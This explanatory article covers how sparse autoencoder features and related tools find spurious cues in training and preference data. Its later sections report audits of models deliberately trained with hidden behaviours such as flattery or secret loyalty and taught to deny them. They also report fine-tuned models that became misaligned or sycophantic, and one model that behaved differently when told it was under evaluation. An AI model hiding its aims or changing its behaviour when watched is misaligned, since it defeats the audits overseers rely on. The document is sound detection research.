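# What sparse autoencoder features have revealed about spurious cues in training and preference data

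## How features label a text, and how that differs from clustering embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers developed SAEs for language models to study the models' internal activity, which is hard to interpret number by number. Many dictionary entries respond to something a person can name, such as casual slang, safety warnings or command-line arguments. Since 2024, researchers have also used SAEs to analyze text itself. They run a document through a language model, note which entries become active, and treat those entries as a list of tags.

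One use of such tags is to inspect the data used to train language models, which is too large for anyone to read in full. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open family of models, contains more than a million examples and about 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Data on this scale contains unintended patterns, and a model can learn them along with what its developers meant to teach it.

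### Fine-tuning, preferences and spurious cues

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it further to be an assistant, and two kinds of data matter here.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. It predicts each token of a response from the prompt and the tokens before it. The training loss usually covers only the response, so the model learns to answer questions rather than to ask them. The model also learns to imitate any habits of the person or model that wrote the examples.

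Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The judge may be a person, but Lambert notes that a strong language model did the rating in most of the popular datasets for training directly on preferences. Some developers don't judge individual pairs. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Every difference in style between the two models then correlates with the label, whether or not it is related to quality.

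A reward model turns such comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a difference of 2 always corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the chosen response is preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

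Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It puts an implicit reward into the same loss, r = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y after prompt x, π_ref is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. DPO therefore directly trains the model to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

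Neither loss includes the reason for a choice. If a judge prefers an answer because it is correct, and the answer also has bold headings, the training example is the same as if the judge had preferred it for the headings. A spurious cue is a property that correlates with a label, a reward or a response in the data but that nobody intended the model to learn. A property can be spurious even if it caused the label. If voters prefer long answers, length does help answers win, but a developer who wanted the model to learn accuracy would still count length as spurious.

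Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe how DPO comes to rely on such properties. They split the features of a response into core features, on which the preference depends, and spurious ones. In their simplified (log-linear) setting, the reward gap for a pair is β θ·Δφ, where Δφ lists the differences between the chosen and rejected response and θ holds the weights the model has learned. A cue can gain weight in two ways:

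- Its average difference is not zero, so that the cue predicts the winner by itself.
- Its differences correlate with differences in a core feature, and the cue inherits some of that feature's predictive power. Moya and colleagues call this leakage.

The first route follows from the formula. At the start of training θ is zero, and the first step changes each weight in proportion to that feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose that bold headings appear in 60 percent of chosen responses and 40 percent of rejected ones. The first step then increases their weight by as much as it increases the weight of a genuine virtue with the same 20-point gap. Both routes depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them.

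The speed at which a network learns spurious features can add to the problem. In the networks that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses, the part of the output that rests on spurious features settles much faster than the part that rests on core features. Machine-learning researchers call this preference for simple features, such as a count of headings over whether an argument holds, simplicity bias.

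Length is the best-documented case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are labelled "chosen" disproportionately often, and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length. Removing this cue is difficult because length can be a fair signal on some prompts and a spurious one on others. The same review reports that two methods that weakened the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

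Moya and colleagues study a remedy that adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the cue, with each side winning half the time. They build the ties by applying a known transformation that changes the cue and leaves the rest of the response roughly unchanged. This requires already knowing what the cue is, and researchers have used SAEs to find such cues.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

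As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single position in the vector is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network handles many more concepts than it has positions, so it spreads each concept over many positions that other concepts also use. Because any one concept is absent from most text, this overlap does little harm to the model and may be possible to undo.

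An SAE attempts this in two steps. In the notation of Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder first turns the activation vector x into a longer vector a:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original from it:

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. In this formula σ is not the logistic curve of the reward model but another simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder's formula is a weighted sum. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, or feature, and the matching number in a gives the amount of that entry that goes into the rebuilt vector. (Some papers, including that of Jiang and colleagues, call the entries of a "latents".)

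Training asks for a faithful reconstruction from few entries. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the common form of the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in a, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Another design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers for each input. A small SAE in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), built on a news article classifier, has 6,144 features, of which at most 8 can be active at once.

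The dictionary is larger than the input (a is longer than x), which leaves room for separate entries for things the model had to represent with shared positions. A large enough network could copy the input through without separating anything, so the SAE is also limited to a few entries per token. Under that limit, the most efficient dictionary has entries that match combinations that recur in the data, and many of those combinations correspond to concepts. No one supplies a list of concepts, so the SAE can contain a feature for a property that the person inspecting the data had not thought of.

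Jiang and colleagues use an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chat conversations. It reads layer 50 of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and has a dictionary of 65,536 features. Nick and Lily's earlier post on the same project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that 121 features are active on average, or about 0.2 percent of the dictionary.

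### From numbers to named tags

A feature begins as a numbered direction without a name. To label it, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten random passages in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and ten in which it was not. The model must state the most specific property that the first ten share and the others lack. It must also consider the words before the marked tokens, because a feature often responds to a pattern that began earlier in the sentence. For most of their work, the researchers reuse the labels that came with the Goodfire SAE, which cover 61,521 of the 65,536 features. The rest may lack labels because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. If so, a dataset could contain a cue related to harmful content that has no label.

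A feature's label is a guess from a handful of examples, and researchers can test it. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) had one language model write each label and a second use it to predict whether the feature would be active on new texts. The median correlation between the second model's confidence and whether the feature was active was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy abstracts and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science abstracts. Labels for SAEs trained on token activations can be less reliable. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) sampled 1,000 features from one such SAE and found that only 17.2 percent tracked a stable concept rather than just a surface pattern. That low figure is less of a problem for studying spurious cues, because some of them, such as formatting habits, are themselves surface patterns.

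Preference labels apply to whole responses, so Jiang and colleagues convert each feature's per-token activations into one value per text by max-pooling, which takes the feature's highest activation on any token. If a "bold headings" feature has activations of 0, 0, 3.1, 0 and 0.4 on a text's five tokens, the text gets 3.1 for that feature. They then reduce each value to yes or no, and a feature in this yes-or-no form is a tag. Each text has 65,536 tags, most of them "no". To compare two sets of texts, an analyst computes the share of texts in each set marked "yes" for each tag, subtracts one share from the other, and sorts the tags by the difference.

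Max-pooling keeps a feature that fires on a single token in a long answer, where averaging would nearly erase it. It also discards how often the feature fired, so one bold heading counts the same as twelve. Longer texts have more tokens on which any feature might fire, so where chosen responses are longer than rejected ones, many tags will appear more often in the chosen responses because of length alone.

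The reader model is the language model that supplies the activations. Researchers originally used SAEs to study the model that the SAE was trained on. Here they study the text, which the reader model need not have written. Llama 3.3 70B can process answers from people or any other model, and the same reader model and SAE can be used for every dataset. The analyst runs the reader model on each text only once and can reuse the tags in later comparisons.

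Other researchers train the SAE on text embeddings instead. A text embedding is a single dense vector that represents a whole text, and its individual dimensions have no readable meaning. O'Neill and colleagues used an OpenAI model to embed about 425,000 abstracts of scientific papers, then trained SAEs with two to nine times as many features as the embedding has dimensions. The equations are the same, but the procedure takes less compute, and there are no tokens to pool because each text already has one vector. However, the SAE can recover only the information that the embedding retains about the text.

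### The simpler alternative: clustering embeddings

Clustering embeddings is a way of exploring large text collections that predates SAEs. Analysts compute an embedding for each text and group texts whose embeddings lie close together. A common algorithm, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A person or a language model then reads some texts from each group and describes the group.

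Consider eight answers from a preference dataset, four about cooking and four about travel.

| Topic | Bold headings | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Yes | 2 | Chosen |
| Cooking | No | 2 | Rejected |
| Travel | Yes | 2 | Chosen |
| Travel | No | 2 | Rejected |

Suppose the embedding has just two dimensions. The first is topic, with cooking at −3 and travel at +3. The second is formatting, with answers at +1 if they have headings and −1 if they don't. K-means with two groups is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the answers and their group's centre. If it splits the eight answers by topic, each lies 1 away from its centre and the total is 8. If it splits them by headings, each lies 3 away and the total is 72, so it splits by topic. Each group is then half chosen and half rejected, like the full data, and an analyst who compares the groups learns nothing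 about what won. The tag "bold headings", by contrast, is present in all four chosen answers and in none of the rejected ones.

With four groups instead of two, k-means would also have separated the texts with headings from those without. Adding groups soon becomes impractical in real data, where texts also differ in subject, language, length and author. If ten two-way differences are each stronger than the cue, isolating it may take as many as 2,048 groups, and someone must still notice what the texts in a group have in common.

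Real embeddings behave much like the toy ones. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by topic (time and distance, money, or counting objects). An embedding model that accepts instructions produced much the same groups, even when instructed to group by style of reasoning. The researchers then clustered the solutions using only the 500 SAE features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". One group now contained solutions that used "First" and "Then" to order the steps, another contained solutions that used "so" and "since" to give reasons, and a third contained solutions that went straight through the calculations. In the ordinary embedding space, these groups were only slightly tighter than random samples of solutions.

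That experiment had an advantage over an open-ended search because someone had already chosen to look at reasoning style. Without any filter, the results were mixed. On film descriptions, the full set of SAE features produced groups based on wording, such as descriptions that open with "The story of", while embeddings grouped them by genre. On chat prompts, chat responses, and a broad sample of web text and documents, the SAE's groups looked much like the topical groups from embeddings.

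### A cue can be in the embedding and not in the clusters

In the toy example, the second dimension of the embedding separates chosen from rejected perfectly, but the clustering did not find this separation. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) show the same thing on real collections in *The Medium Is Not the Message*. Embeddings encode topic, style, language and source together, and the largest differences determine the clusters. When they pooled summaries of US congressional bills with senators' tweets, many clusters consisted mostly of one source or the other.

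They then applied a linear method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to tell the sources apart. On a mix of bill summaries and newspaper articles, this made the clusters match the true policy topics more closely for all ten embedding models they tried. For one small model, purity, which measures how much each cluster is dominated by a single topic, rose from 0.35 to 0.51. Because the method only removes information, the topics must already have been in the embeddings, hidden by the stronger difference between sources.

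By the same reasoning, embeddings may still encode a spurious cue that clustering fails to find. In preference data, the label showing which response was chosen can help extract the cue. An analyst can subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's, which cancels much of their shared topic, or fit a linear classifier to predict which response was chosen. Some researchers train an SAE on these embedding differences.

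Embeddings preserve some cues better than others. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 chat responses and tried to predict each SAE tag from the response's ordinary embedding. Some tags were easy to predict, including those for musical artists, renewable energy and religious ceremonies. The hardest included web addresses, statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, and linking phrases such as "for example". The hard tags had labels about as accurate as the easy ones, so poor labels do not seem to explain the gap. The gap also does not cleanly separate content from form, since a tag for German punctuation at the end of a sentence was among the easiest, presumably because a text's language strongly affects its embedding.

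When the embedding encodes the cue, a classifier can use it to predict the preferred response without identifying the cue. The classifier's weights are on unnamed dimensions, so the analyst has to read high-scoring and low-scoring responses to work out what each group has in common. An SAE tag comes with a proposed name, which the analyst can check against the texts.

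## Tests in which the pattern was planted

Nobody has a complete list of the spurious cues in a real dataset, so it is hard to know how many a search has missed. Researchers can therefore plant a pattern themselves and check whether the search finds it. Success shows that the method can find a pattern of that kind and strength, but not how many false leads it produces or how well it would find patterns that nobody would think to plant.

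### Injected correlations

Jiang and colleagues mixed ten texts written by a language model into 990 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, papers, code and other documents. Some of the planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative opinions on economics in academic prose. The economics texts linked economics to both an academic tone and conservatism. None of the texts had a label such as "chosen" or "rejected". The task was to find any two properties that unexpectedly go together.

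A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs, so the researchers needed a score to sort them by. They used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i,j) = log[p(i,j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i,j)

p(i) is the share of texts with tag i, p(j) is the share with tag j, and p(i,j) is the share with both. The fraction inside the first logarithm compares how often the two tags occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Dividing by −log p(i,j) scales the result so that it is 1 if the tags only occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together.

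Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts have tag i, 8 have tag j and 6 have both. If the tags were independent, an average of 0.08 texts would have both, so the actual count is 75 times what we would expect by chance. The NPMI is log 75 / −log 0.006, or 4.32 / 5.12, which is about 0.84.

The score favours rare pairs. Two tags that each appear in 500 of the 1,000 texts, and appear together in 400, get only about 0.51, even though 80 percent of the texts with one tag also have the other. This helps when the pattern is in ten texts out of a thousand, but it also gives high scores to coincidences. Two tags that each occur only once, in the same text, get the maximum of 1. So the score is only useful for tags that occur at least a few times.

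Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting because the two tags mean nearly the same thing, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore embedded the feature labels and kept only pairs whose labels were dissimilar. In a larger version of the test, a pair had to have an NPMI above 0.8 and a label similarity below 0.2. They also dropped pairs with labels about syntax, which they considered less interesting. A search for spurious cues could miss some formatting habits as a result, since those might have syntax labels.

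Pairs that matched the planted links passed the filters. The researchers counted a pair as a match if its labels contained certain keywords, and for the Croatian texts they also accepted "Russian" and "Slavic". An analyst who did not know what had been planted might have had to read the texts to identify the language as Croatian. The method also worked when between 0.1 and 1 percent of 10,000 texts were planted. The proportion of relevant pairs among those that passed rose with that percentage.

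For comparison, the researchers gave the 1,000 texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different properties. They repeated this with the texts in ten different orders. The model found a given planted link in some orders but not others, even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output.

The 10,000 texts did not fit into the model's context window, so the researchers split them into ten batches of 1,000. The table shows how many batches the model found each link in, at each percentage of planted texts.

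| Planted link | 0.2% planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At the two higher rates, every link appeared at least once across the ten answers, though among as many as 100 proposals. At 0.2 percent, a batch held only two planted texts on average, and the model missed three of the four links altogether. Tags avoid this problem because a program can count them over the whole collection at once. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, for their language-model work, so a stronger model with a longer context window might do better.

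The researchers did not try embedding clustering on this task, but it might have found one of the links. The Croatian texts would probably have formed their own group because of their language, and anyone who read the texts in that group would have noticed the emojis. The baseball texts would more likely have been grouped with other texts about sport, with nothing to draw attention to the slang.

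### Known tones and film genres

In another test, Jiang and colleagues compared two sets of texts that differed in a known way. GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in each of 13 tones, and the researchers looked for the tags that had become more common. They did the same with film descriptions, comparing those of one genre with 500 from outside it. GPT-5 then graded the top five tags against the true difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres.

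The results behind these averages varied by tone. For the "casual" tone, the top tag was about casual slang and informal speech, which is exactly right. For "organized", it was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which received half a point. For "imaginative", it was about groups of people who gather to share stories. That tag received no points, and an analyst would hardly have guessed the change in tone from it.

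A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference. Its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. SAE features therefore seem to offer no gain in accuracy when a single strong difference separates two sets and the analyst already knows which sets to compare. The injected correlations are better evidence for the features, because the pattern was in a few texts and nobody had said which ones.

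### Goblins in the training data

Neither test involved training a model on the altered texts, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes training on planted patterns. Bhalla and colleagues work with Goodfire, the company whose SAE Jiang and colleagues used. Bhalla's team started with Dolci, the open fine-tuning and preference data behind the Olmo models, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. The planted traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, a refusal to take sides, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into answers, for example by calling a memory problem a "memory goblin".

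For the goblin trait, they altered both stages of training:

- In the SFT data, a language model rewrote about 5 percent of the responses (87,000) to include goblins.
- In the preference data, GPT-4.1-mini wrote new pairs of responses for about 5 percent of the prompts (13,680 pairs). The chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one answered the same prompt without them.

They also altered the SFT data, because preference training can hardly reinforce a behaviour that the model never shows. After training, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to standard benchmark tasks, ten times the share of the data that contained them. The DPO loss suggests one reason. Whenever the responses in a planted pair differed in goblins, the preferred response was the one with goblins, and hardly any other pair in the dataset would have trained the model against mentioning them.

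The researchers then tried four ways of preventing the model from learning the trait:

- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward during training.
- Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the training prompts, which the researchers leave out when they later use the model.
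- Token filtering removes the words that express the trait from the training signal.

These methods greatly reduced the planted traits. Token filtering worked less well for traits such as formality, which are spread over a whole response.

Three of the four methods need a way to measure the trait. Bhalla and colleagues used a single direction in the model's activations rather than an SAE. To find it, they asked GPT-4.1-mini for a separate set of responses with and without the trait, averaged the model's activations over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This requires someone to name the concept in advance. On responses to 200 new prompts, the goblin direction perfectly separated those with the trait from those without it. The experiment therefore tested whether people who know about an unwanted pattern, and can produce examples of it, can stop a model from learning it.

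Goodfire goes further in its post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, writing that its pipeline was able to "identify and intervene on" the goblin pattern and presenting this as proof that the method can both find and fix a problem. The pipeline does include a search with SAE features, which the researchers also ran on the unaltered Dolci data. But the paper does not describe anyone running that search in the goblin experiment without already knowing about the goblins. The post does not report how high the pattern ranked or how many other candidates the search produced.

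Even a successful blind search would have been weak evidence that SAE features are useful here. "Goblin" is a rare word, and a simple word count of the chosen and rejected responses would probably have ranked it at or near the top. Overconfidence would be a harder test, because no single word identifies it.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can also plant a pattern in a model by training it to have a hidden aim or habit. Investigators who have not been told the aim or habit then try to identify it. In an early blind test of this kind, teams that inspected active SAE features identified the model's hidden objective, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

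Features performed less well in later audits of openly released models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. Further training taught the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

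The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

One tool was a Goodfire SAE for the same model and layer that Jiang and colleagues used. Here it analyzed the activity of the model under investigation instead of its training data. The tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 most active features on each token, and dropped the tokens whose features had no common theme.

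This gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. In this tool, a second language model writes many different openings of texts, and the model under investigation continues them.

The agent may be part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surfaced the right evidence in separate tests often failed to help during an audit, because the agent used them too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same features.

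None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark measures only what features add to a conversation with the model. The training data is public, so researchers could also test what features add to a search of it by embedding similarity. That test would not be very demanding for the models trained on transcripts, because half of the 6,000 transcripts for each model demonstrate the hidden behaviour, and an investigator could probably spot it by reading a few dozen at random.

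If the pattern were harder to spot, the result would depend on how much the investigator already knew. An embedding search needs a query or some examples. Szablewski and colleagues used embeddings to find preference pairs on a topic they had already chosen, such as the military. A language model labelled a sample until they had at least 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant examples. They then trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of these examples and ran it on the full dataset. An investigator who doesn't know the hidden aim has no topic to search for. A list of features that are unusually common in the data could suggest topics, but AuditBench did not test this.

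### Tracing a known behaviour back to features

Sometimes an investigator already has examples of the bad behaviour and wants to know what inside the model produces it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe two such cases at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. In the first, OpenAI had fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, and the model also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

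The researchers collected pairs of responses to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. There were 35 pairs in the first case and 148 in the second. They wanted to know which features had made the bad response more likely. The direct method is to set one feature at a time to its average level and see how the probability of the response changes, but their SAEs typically have about two million features. They therefore used an approximation called attribution, which needs only the slope of the loss:

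attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the model's activation vector on a token of the prompt, and ā is its average over many prompts. The vector d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, which describes how the loss changes when a changes slightly. The loss is low when the response is likely.

Suppose a feature is 2 units above its average, and each unit lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.3. Its attribution for that response is 0.6. If each unit lowers the loss on the acceptable response by only 0.1, its attribution for that response is 0.2, and the difference of 0.4 counts as evidence that the feature favours the bad response. A feature at its average level gets an attribution of zero, however strongly it could affect the response. The approximation is poor when the effect of each unit on the loss changes a lot between the feature's average and actual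 levels.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening each feature. A language model graded the new responses. For comparison, they tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without being related to the behaviour.

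*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on bad medical advice and compared their features before and after. From the 200 features that had shifted most in each model, the author picked ten that seemed relevant, including some for villains, sarcasm and manipulation. Switching off those ten made misaligned answers much rarer but did not eliminate them. In the Llama model, however, the same features had also grown stronger after training on good advice, by a surprising amount.

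The same feature ranked first in both of OpenAI's cases. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53 percent and unwanted endorsement of users' beliefs by 40 percent. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments. It described the model's responses under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, and the researchers named the feature "provocative". A label based only on example texts would have missed much of the feature's effect on the model.

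This method traces a behaviour to a feature but doesn't identify the training examples responsible. An analyst could try to find them by looking for training examples with the same tag. In the health case that might not work well, because a response can contain false medical information without being political or provocative.

### How the training method affects the search

In AuditBench, audit success depended heavily on how a behaviour had been trained into the model. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of models trained on documents. Tools gave only modest gains on models trained on demonstrations, and these gains largely disappeared when the models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not ensure that all versions showed the behaviour equally often, so some models may have been easier to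 audit because they misbehaved more.

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed the quirk about equally often. The training methods included SFT on demonstrations, SFT on documents and DPO, each applied to a finished model. They also mixed examples of the quirk into Olmo 2's original preference data, where they made up less than 2.5 percent of the pairs, and repeated that stage of training, which is closer to how an unintended habit would arise in practice.

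The quirks were still much easier to detect in some models than in others. One method tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. With its help, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent of the time when the quirk had been part of the original preference data. The average was 16.3 percent for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one quirk to the next. Among the submarine models, the quirk was harder to detect in those trained on fully synthetic data than in those trained on adapted real data.

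These figures concern searches inside a model. A search of the training data does not depend on the training method in the same way, since a text has the same tags whichever model trains on it. It does depend on how much of the data contains the pattern, which was up to 1 percent in the injected correlations, 5 percent in the goblin experiment, and half of the transcripts in AuditBench. An unintended cue can be rarer than any of these, or limited to one kind of prompt.

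Szablewski and colleagues also tested SAE features on 12 of the models based on Gemma 3 1B. They listed the features whose activity had increased most from the original model, and had a language model judge how many of those features' labels related to the quirk. To estimate how many would seem related by chance, they applied the judge for one quirk to models with the other. On 50 generic prompts, only one of the 12 models exceeded this chance level, and only slightly (0.062 against 0.057).

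Prompts about the military gave a much clearer result, with all five submarine models above the noise level. Prompts about food helped far less with the Italian food models. The noise estimates are rough because each rests on seven control scores, and the study used a single SAE with 16,384 features. Still, submarine-related features stood out clearly only when the researchers already knew which subject to ask about and had the original model for comparison. Without that comparison, even the unaltered Gemma model exceeded the noise level on these prompts.

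## Tags on chat transcripts and model answers

Outsiders studying a newly released model often have no access to its training data and no planted pattern to look for, but they can compare its answers with other models' answers to the same prompts. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A habit in the answers is only indirect evidence about training, because it may come from the fine-tuning examples, the preference data or a deliberate decision by the developer.

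### From tag counts to a checked difference

To compare two sets of texts, the analyst finds the share of texts in each set that have a given tag and subtracts one share from the other. To find what is unusual about one model among ten, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest share among the other nine. If 60 percent of one model's answers have a tag, and the other models range from 5 to 40 percent, the difference is 20 percentage points. If two models have a habit equally often and the other eight have it less often, the difference is zero for both.

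The resulting list is hard to use as it stands, because many tags overlap and some have poor labels. The researchers process it in four steps:

1. They keep up to 200 tags with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 points.
2. A language model writes a new label for each tag from examples in the answers.
3. A language model merges the tags into at most ten hypotheses, each describing a property that a response either has or lacks.
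4. A language model acting as judge reads every response and decides whether it has each property. A hypothesis counts as valid if the judge's shares differ by more than 1 point.

The percentages in the results come from the judge's verdicts rather than from the tags.

### What distinguished the models

Grok-4, a 2025 model from xAI, ended its answers with an offer of further help far more often than nine other leading models, 46 points ahead of the next model, GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues also report that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often, by 20 points. One prompt was a riddle about a carton of eggs that ended with a question about how many eggs had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had a carton and no basket, then gave a different answer for each reading of the question.

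The 20-point figure is uncertain because the paper's full list of valid hypotheses lists it under disclaimers about how reliable or subjective an answer is. The hypothesis about asking users for more context, which is closer to clarifying ambiguities, has a difference of 46 points.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B led the other models by 38 points in how often it used tables, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led by 51 points in how often it opened with an eager phrase such as "Of course!"

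The finding most like a spurious cue concerns LLaVA-Next, an image-and-text model whose developers built its language part by fine-tuning an older model, Vicuna-7B. LLaVA-Next put stray words such as "nobody" or "everybody" into its answers more often than Vicuna did (+8.6 points) and was more often sarcastic (+5 points). In one example, it politely refused a sexual request and then added a remark beginning with "nobody". It seems unlikely that anyone wanted to teach the model this, but the researchers did not search the fine-tuning data for the source.

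This case also shows that a summary can hide a glitch. The closest entry in the full list describes responses that appeal to common knowledge with generalized claims (+15.9 points). The model that wrote the summary may have mistaken the stray words for a style of argument.

The same method can compare one model under two conditions. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated. With the prompt, the model more often set out its thinking in a structured way (+19 points) and gave formal definitions (+18 points).

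### Trends from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5

Jiang and colleagues collected answers from five OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) to look for gradual changes. They kept only the tags whose share rose with every new model, sorted them by total rise, and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses.

Each model generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs or criticisms. Lists and hyphenated technical terms became more common. Personalized offers of further help appeared with GPT-4.1. If newer models write longer answers, length alone could explain some of these increases.

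A change may also be limited to one kind of prompt, so the researchers looked for pairs of tags, one in the prompt and one in the response, whose association grew stronger across model generations. From the about 70 pairs that passed their filters, they chose one that linked role-play prompts with poetic descriptions of nature, largely because it interested them. After relabelling the second tag, they predicted that newer models would increasingly describe objects as if they were alive when playing a character. The trend held on 185 new role-play prompts, and GPT-5 did this almost every time. This is stronger evidence than they had for the general trends, because the judge checked those only on the answers that had suggested them. The result does not show how many of the other pairs would have passed the same test.

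### Comparison with a language model that reads the answers

Jiang and colleagues compared tags with two language-model baselines. In both, a model reads the responses to each prompt and lists the differences. One baseline then summarizes these lists in batches. The other embeds the listed differences, groups them into ten clusters with k-means, and has a model describe each cluster. The table shows how many million tokens each method processed to produce its hypotheses.

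| Comparison | Tags | Summarized differences | Clustered differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| With and without the system prompts | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The baselines used roughly two to eight times as many tokens as the tag method. The gap was largest when many models were compared, because the tags for each answer can be reused, while the baselines must read the answers again for every comparison. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, because in two of the three comparisons most of the tag method's tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader model, while the baselines mainly used the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash.

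The two baselines found much of the same behaviour. The clustered-differences baseline found Grok-4's invitations to continue, with the same 46-point gap, and both baselines found its attention to ambiguity, with gaps of about 18 points. Both also found that GPT-OSS-120B tended to add a short "TL;DR" summary, a tendency missing from the valid tag-based hypotheses. Neither baseline reported LLaVA-Next's stray words.

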